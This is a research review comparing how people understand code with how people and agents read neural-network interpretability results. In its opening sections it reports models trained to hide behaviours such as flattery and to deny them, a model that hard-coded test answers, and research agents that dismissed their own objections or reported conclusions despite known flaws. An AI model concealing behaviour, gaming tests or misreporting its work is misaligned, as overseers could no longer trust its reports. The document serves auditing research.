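In Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, agents took the place of the human teams in auditing games.

Each of 56 language models had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing the regulation of AI, and was trained not to confess it. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

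With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, without examining the audited model's internals. Tools that did examine the internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

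Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" because some tools surfaced relevant evidence without leading the agent to better conclusions. For one model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, because features about regulation prompted the agent to ask about policy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Parnin and Orso's students made a similar mistake when they clicked on the faulty line and moved on.

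Evidence can also distract the agent. In one condition, it could read another auditing agent's summaries of its conversations with the model. In runs where the agent used the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone, and in half of the runs with summaries it used those questions to pursue ideas from them. The overall success rate fell to 30.9 percent.

More evidence can make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), audit reports cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence when the auditor had evidence from inside the model, and 3.9 when it had only the model's visible behaviour. But reports still cited 9.7 when the internal evidence was shuffled as a check on relevance. Some increase was likely anyway, because the packages of internal evidence were about six times as large as the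 behaviour-only ones. A reader who counts citations would learn almost nothing about whether they support the conclusion.

### An agent that argued away its own doubt

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 attempts by AI agents at research tasks in seven sciences. One agent used data it had generated itself to study how accurately models could detect slip. It concluded that no model exceeded 85 percent and that its hypothesis was therefore refuted.

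In its log, the agent raised the objection that its artificial data might be harder than real data, and wrote, "This is plausible." It then dismissed the objection with three arguments that didn't address it and kept its conclusion, even though accuracy had reached 100 percent in an earlier version of the experiment with a stronger signal in the data. Fei and colleagues classify this as confirmation bias. The agent was defending a negative result, so the bias favored the conclusion it had reached rather than its original hypothesis.

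Fei and colleagues also report that in 82.5 percent of attempts, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and delivered the conclusion without fixing it. Another AI agent labelled the attempts, and although its labels agreed well with those of human experts overall, they are less confident about this group of failures. The tasks also weren't about interpretability. Still, the result is encouraging for a human reviewer, who can often find the objection by reading far enough into the log.

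### What programmers understand of code they didn't write

Programmers who use AI to write code are in a similar position to someone who receives an agent's explanation, and researchers have tested how well they understand that code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method themselves and produce another with a chatbot. The researchers then gave participants an unannounced test, asking them to find faults planted in both methods and in a third that they had never seen.

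| | Own code | Code made with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching (minutes:seconds) | 2:03 | 2:33 | 4:08 |
| Average time programming | 24:41 | 14:31 | None |
| Median self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | Not asked |

Chatbot users understood the chatbot's code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in the chatbot's.

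The two times add up to 26:44 for people's own code and 17:04 for the chatbot's, so slower searching offset very little of the time saved. The result could be different for a larger program or a fault that turns up months later.

Of the 33 people whose confidence ratings the researchers could use, 18 rated their understanding of their own code and the chatbot's equally, 12 rated their own higher and three rated the chatbot's higher. But people who gave higher ratings did find faults faster, and everyone said in interviews that they generally understand generated code less well. Some had chosen not to test their understanding, including one who said, "That's a problem for my future self."

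A second experiment had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding task, and 26 without it scored 0.69. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the students who had used AI scored lower than the others, 0.41 compared with 0.53. Only 14 of the 29 could accurately recall a line of the code they had just handed in, compared with 22 of the 26 who had worked without AI.

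When AI explains existing code instead of writing it, the results are less clear. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 students six pieces of Java to read, three of them with Google's Gemini to help:

- **Understanding:** Average quiz scores were 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without. About half of all quizzes had perfect scores, so the test could easily have missed a benefit.
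- **Speed:** The experiment set minimum and maximum reading times, so it can't show whether Gemini saved any.
- **Perceived effort:** Ratings of workload and difficulty didn't differ significantly. But the students also had to press a button whenever a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated, and they were 11 percent slower with Gemini, a sign that they had less attention to spare.

The students in the experiment weren't asked how sure they were of their answers. About a quarter of them read Gemini's explanation instead of the code, and one of these felt they had "missed a lot of vital information" as a result.

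How people use the AI seems to matter a good deal. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers did better at changing existing code with the assistant GitHub Copilot but showed no gain in understanding it. Those who understood the code best repeatedly inspected and revised it. This doesn't prove that checking improved their understanding, because the study had only 15 participants and careful people may both check more and understand more.

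People can also understand much more when an explanation sits next to the thing it explains. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short AI explanations to the lines of newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2 percent of questions correctly with Ivie and 65 percent with an ordinary chatbot in the editor. With Ivie, they answered faster and rated their understanding at the top of the scale. Everyone in this comparison had AI help, so we can't tell from it whether AI help is better than none.

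### Reverse engineering with and without people

Reading a network is more like reverse engineering than ordinary programming, and *Decompiling the Synergy* studied people doing reverse engineering with a language model's help. The study combined a survey of 153 people with two security challenges, and its assistant ran on GPT-4o by default, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025). *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such help improves performance.

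The study's main measure needs care, because it combines two things:

understanding rate = points for understanding / time taken

Someone who earns six points in two hours has the same rate as someone who earns three in one hour. A higher rate could therefore mean that people understood more or that they understood the same amount sooner, and the rate does not measure confidence.

Doria and colleagues then gave the same two challenges, each worth seven points for understanding, to nine AI agents working without a person, and compared them with the best human participants. Three agents, running on GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, scored within one point of those people on both challenges and worked far faster.

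They worked differently, however. People followed the program's structure and kept returning to functions they had already read. The successful agents jumped around, collected large amounts of code and rarely reread any of it. A reviewer may therefore find an agent's route hard to follow even when its answer is right.

### Whether the human bottleneck disappears

Supporters of interpretability agents argue that people are the bottleneck, since circuit analysis takes experts a long time and models keep getting larger. The reverse engineering results support this view because agents already match very good people at that related task. Many of the benchmark failures are also ordinary coding errors, which newer models should make less often. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model and accept that the gap between tools and agents may narrow.

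The opposing view is that agents shift the bottleneck to judging the explanation. A person still has to do that, now without having watched the evidence accumulate. This view is supported by Claude Code's untested answers, which were right as often as those of an agent that ran tests, and by the research agent that wrote down a good objection and then argued it away. In the programming experiments, people also understood less of what they delegated.

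The second view fits the evidence better wherever someone has to rely on a particular explanation. But the loss of understanding in Oertel and colleagues' experiment was moderate, and participants were partly aware of it. An agent that is often right may be enough for a first pass over thousands of features, where a later test will catch most mistakes.

Nobody seems to have measured how well people judge an interpretability agent's report. Khan and colleagues' circuits would make this fairly easy, because the correct role of every part is known. Experimenters could show people a mix of correct and incorrect reports, ask them to accept or reject each one, and record their accuracy, time and confidence. Half the participants could also see which of the agent's tests had failed or had never been run. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping such tests visible to human reviewers, and the experiment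 would show whether reviewers use them.

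## How far findings about code carry over to neural networks

Programmers and users of interpretability tools both have limited time and patience, so mistakes that come from how people think should be similar in both groups. The groups may differ in the mistakes that come from the material they study, because a trained network is unlike a program in several important ways.

### Nobody wrote the network

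*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Training rewards a network for good answers, whether or not a person would recognise the method that produced them.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. A programmer would write this in one line, but the network turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry. An expert who searched the network for the usual way of adding would not have found it.

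This weakens the findings about plans and conventions more than any others. The programmers Koenemann and Robertson studied predicted `puthead` from `putfoot` because they assumed a rational author. With a network, the same assumption could lead people to look for a mechanism that isn't there. But networks have regularities of their own. Hu and colleagues cite research in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even when different components carried it out.

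### The units depend on the method

Everyone who opens a source file sees the same functions and variables, but the features a sparse autoencoder finds in a neural network can depend on the random seed, which sets the starting point for training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the seed. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds.

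Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features come back. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and gave each feature a score:

reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a matching feature) / 95

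The average was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent, because the models and the numbers of features differed.

Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features responded to surface details more often, and 39 percent of their automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11 percent for stable features. A user could reasonably be more suspicious of a feature whose description mentions substrings.

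But a feature that doesn't reappear isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one run finds three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another run finds these three:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity between one of them and an axis is the vector's coordinate on that axis. The largest coordinate is 2/3, or about 0.67, so no pair counts as a match, even though both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found an approximate version of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs covered similar regions although the individual features differed.

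Findings about names therefore carry over with a complication, because two users with different sparse autoencoders could both have accurate labels and still describe the network differently. Programmers who disagree about `invoiceTotal` are at least talking about the same variable. Whether a mechanism looks concentrated or scattered also depends partly on the sparse autoencoder. Conclusions about groups of features, like those in the Dallas example, are probably safer than conclusions about single features.

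### Approximate diagrams and exact experiments

A line of code has a fixed meaning. `IREC = 0` always sets the variable to zero, so the programmer who followed `IREC` through the database program could be sure of each step. Someone who follows the arrows in a circuit diagram just as carefully can still be wrong about the network, because the arrows describe a substitute model that may behave differently.

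Pennington's results about control flow have no clear counterpart in neural networks. A program's loops and branches determine which lines run, but a typical language model runs the same layers in the same order whatever the prompt. The arrows in an attribution graph are closer to data flow, which the programmers she studied found harder to understand at first.

However, experiments are easier to run on a network than on a program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any internal value at any point. Programmers can do much of this with a debugger, but a program may depend on a clock, a server or a device that they don't have.

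Letovsky and Soloway's programmers sometimes skipped a check because it looked like too much work. Such findings carry over less well to neural networks when experiments are easy to run. The problem remains, though, because the user still has to think of the right test and interpret the result. Claude Code could have intervened on all the circuits that Khan and colleagues gave it, but did so on only about half. People outside the company that made a model often can't run such tests, because they don't have its parameters.

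### People who read compiled programs

Reverse engineers usually work without the original names, comments or documentation, so they are the closest human comparison. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, interviewed 16 of them, all with at least three years' experience. Each one chose a program they had recently investigated and repeated the work on a shared screen while the interviewer asked questions. The researchers saw three phases:

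1. **Overview:** Fifteen of the 16 listed the text strings in the program and its calls to outside code. Seven ran the program to see what it did.
2. **Sub-component scanning:** They skimmed promising parts for beacons. One participant saw the addresses of well-known websites next to code for opening connections, and realised that the program was checking whether it was online.
3. **Focused experimentation:** Thirteen ran the code under chosen conditions to test a specific hypothesis. Nine read line by line when the code was simple or hard to run, but nobody was seen reading more than 50 lines this way. One of them stopped reading a function when he saw it counting from 0 to 51 and realised that it was handling a deck of cards.

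The reverse engineers then went back to scanning with what they had learned. Votipka and colleagues found no equivalent of the reverse engineers' initial overview in studies of ordinary programmers, who usually know where to start from a fault report or a requested change. Someone who opens a feature browser often has no such starting point, so tools for networks probably need an overview too. But it would have to contain something other than strings and familiar constants, which are clues left by a program's author.

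Several participants worked mainly in a decompiler, though they knew it makes mistakes. One explained that it "is only wrong in specific ways". When it showed him what looked like an infinite loop, he concluded that the decompiler was wrong, because in programming "no one does anything all that odd". Users of circuit diagrams, which are also approximate, can learn where their tools tend to fail, but they can't dismiss a result just because it is strange, since the network may really be doing something strange.

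This study can't show which methods work best. It had few participants, and they were repeating investigations whose outcome they already knew.

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured behaviour more directly. The researchers asked 72 people to work out what two small programs did from their machine instructions. Participants could read only one block of instructions at a time, so the researchers knew exactly what each person had looked at. Experts took 92 minutes on average and novices 340. Part of that gap comes from the definition of an expert, because the researchers counted only people who finished within 172 minutes.

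The median expert never looked at 24 of the 155 blocks, compared with 6 for the median novice. Experts also took under two seconds to dismiss 22 percent of the blocks they visited. These results give some support to Yona's view that experts avoid needless detail. But 61 blocks weren't needed for the solution, so even the median expert looked at many of them. None of the strategies for moving through the programs was significantly faster than the others. In a later discussion of Nanda's notes, Yona agreed that learners first need to know in detail how the machine works.

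Even the experienced reverse engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) had difficulty managing their hypotheses and organising their results. A tool that recorded each hypothesis and the tests run on it might help both reverse engineers and people who study neural networks.

*Decompiling the Synergy* found that novice reverse engineers gained understanding about 98 percent faster with a language model's help, which matched the rate of experts, who benefited little from the model. People worked through well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster with the model, but its answers were worse on large or novel code. Most of what a neural network does is novel in this sense, so the gain may not carry over to interpreting networks.

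Florian Magin, a reverse engineer who has worked on automating the job, thinks that accounts like Yona's leave out the tools. In a comment on Nanda's notes, he argued that modern reverse engineering is feasible only because of decades of work on automation. Before a person starts reading a large program, the standard tools may spend hours mapping its control flow, tracing its data and decompiling it. The person can then work from the decompiled code and switch to a lower level when in doubt.

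Magin concludes that interpretability has more to learn from this automation than from manual technique, though he admits to a personal bias. He has a good point, since the experts whom Votipka and colleagues observed could read so little code because their tools had already done much of the analysis. Interpretability tools are only a few years old and don't yet reliably provide the same help.

The form of the display can also affect how well AI agents perform. Doria and colleagues found that weaker agents did much better at reverse engineering when they were given the whole decompiled program, while raw machine instructions helped less. The strongest agents showed no significant change.

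### Neuroscience and statistics as better models

Hu and colleagues draw on neuroscience instead of software. Unlike a program, a brain resembles a neural network in having no author or labelled parts and in spreading information over many cells.

Their best argument is that neuroscientists have already made the mistake that interpretability researchers risk making. Neuroscientists found cells that responded to faces and were tempted to treat such cells as the explanation of how the brain recognises things. Later work showed that this could miss a lot. In one part of the brain, researchers could still read out information about a task after excluding every cell that responded selectively to it. Similarly, researchers studying image networks found units that responded to recognisable objects, and then found that this selectivity was a poor guide to how much a unit mattered.

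Neuroscience also offers experiments for studying systems with built-in backups. Before a mouse moves, activity in both halves of one brain region predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but it didn't recover in time when they silenced both. Each half could evidently maintain the plan and restore the other. Parts of a language model can also compensate for one another, and studies of programmers offer little guidance on how to investigate this.

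*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which warns about plausible findings from untrained networks, proposes statistics as the model. Researchers would decide in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to consider, and how to measure mistakes. They could then compare explanations by their average error:

average error = (total error over all questions) / (number of questions)

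The software analogy faces a serious objection when two incompatible explanations of a network tie for the lowest error. A programmer who is unsure what a line of code does can usually find out by reading more carefully, but researchers can't choose between tied explanations this way and should report both.

Methods from neuroscience can also mislead. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network learned both perfectly, but the simple property accounted for more than half of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the complicated one for only about 5 percent. Several standard neuroscience methods treat variation as a sign of importance, so they would suggest that the network mostly computes the simple property.

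Neuroscience and statistics are better guides than research on programmers to what a network is like and what evidence an explanation needs. Research on programmers is useful for studying the person who reads the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately leaves this reader out because its framework isn't meant for studies of what people understand. The reader still matters a great deal because, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science" that depends on human judgement.

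### Casper's criticism

In a series of essays from early 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety borrowed too little from earlier work and had reinvented or renamed several existing ideas. For example, they used the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" in writing about neurons that respond to several unrelated things, although others had studied much the same problem as "entanglement" since 2012.

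Casper also argued that working out a network's mechanism is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification. Synthesis is very hard for large problems, so he didn't expect handmade explanations of toy networks to lead to explanations of large ones. He wanted software to generate the hypotheses about mechanisms. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he called for a mix of basic science and engineering applications.

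Some readers agreed with him. One pointed out that a recent method for testing explanations resembled earlier work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. One of the method's developers replied that they knew the earlier work but had forgotten to cite it, and that they considered their own method importantly different.

Others objected that research groups often use different names for similar ideas, and that looking at an old problem in a new way can be productive. They said that to show real duplication, Casper would need to point to earlier papers that made the same points with similar experiments. They also pointed out that toy problems have often led to useful theories in science. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes neglect in the other direction, by a separate group of researchers who interpreted language models and were at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work.

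One reader asked why Casper hadn't mentioned reverse engineering, since Olah and Nanda had both written about it. Casper answered that their posts drew analogies but didn't provide methods. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with software, because an analogy is useful only if it leads to something people can build or test, such as an experiment with misleading feature labels.

Since then, the field has moved some way towards what Casper wanted. AI agents now generate hypotheses about circuits, though they use language models rather than the symbolic methods he favoured. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

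### Which findings carry over

The direct evidence in this table comes from attribution maps and similar charts. "Doubtful" means the finding depends on something programs have and networks lack.

| Finding about programmers | Does it apply to users of interpretability tools? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People often miss a fault after a tool has led them to it | Direct evidence | People with attribution maps mostly failed to identify defective image classifiers |
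| People trust plausible output without checking it | Direct evidence | Data scientists accepted a false spike at age 38 |
| People's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to whether it helped | Direct evidence | Ratings of explanations didn't predict how well people could predict a model |
| People consider few hypotheses, and many are wrong | Plausible but untested | Users can look at only a small part of a network |
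| A reliable ranking of suspicious places saves time | Plausible but untested | Patching can rank parts of a network in a similar way |
| A misleading name can be worse than none | Plausible but untested | Feature labels are often incomplete, but nobody has compared right and wrong ones |
| People misjudge a mechanism when they see only one part of it | Plausible but untested | Features often act together |
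| A diagram helps most with questions it answers explicitly | Plausible but untested | Attribution graphs show active features and leave out inactive ones |
| People prefer positive tests, and some keep a refuted hypothesis | Plausible but untested | Labels suggest positive tests, and failed interventions are easy to explain away |
| People understand code less well when an AI wrote it | Plausible but untested | Users of AI agents don't see the evidence build up |
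| Experts recognise a purpose from shared conventions | Doubtful | A network has no author who learned those conventions |
| Experts first organise what they read by control flow | Doubtful | A typical language model runs the same steps on every prompt |
| Careful tracing settles what the code does | Doubtful | A circuit diagram is only an approximation |
| Experts can leave most of a program unread | Doubtful | They rely on familiar patterns and mature tools |
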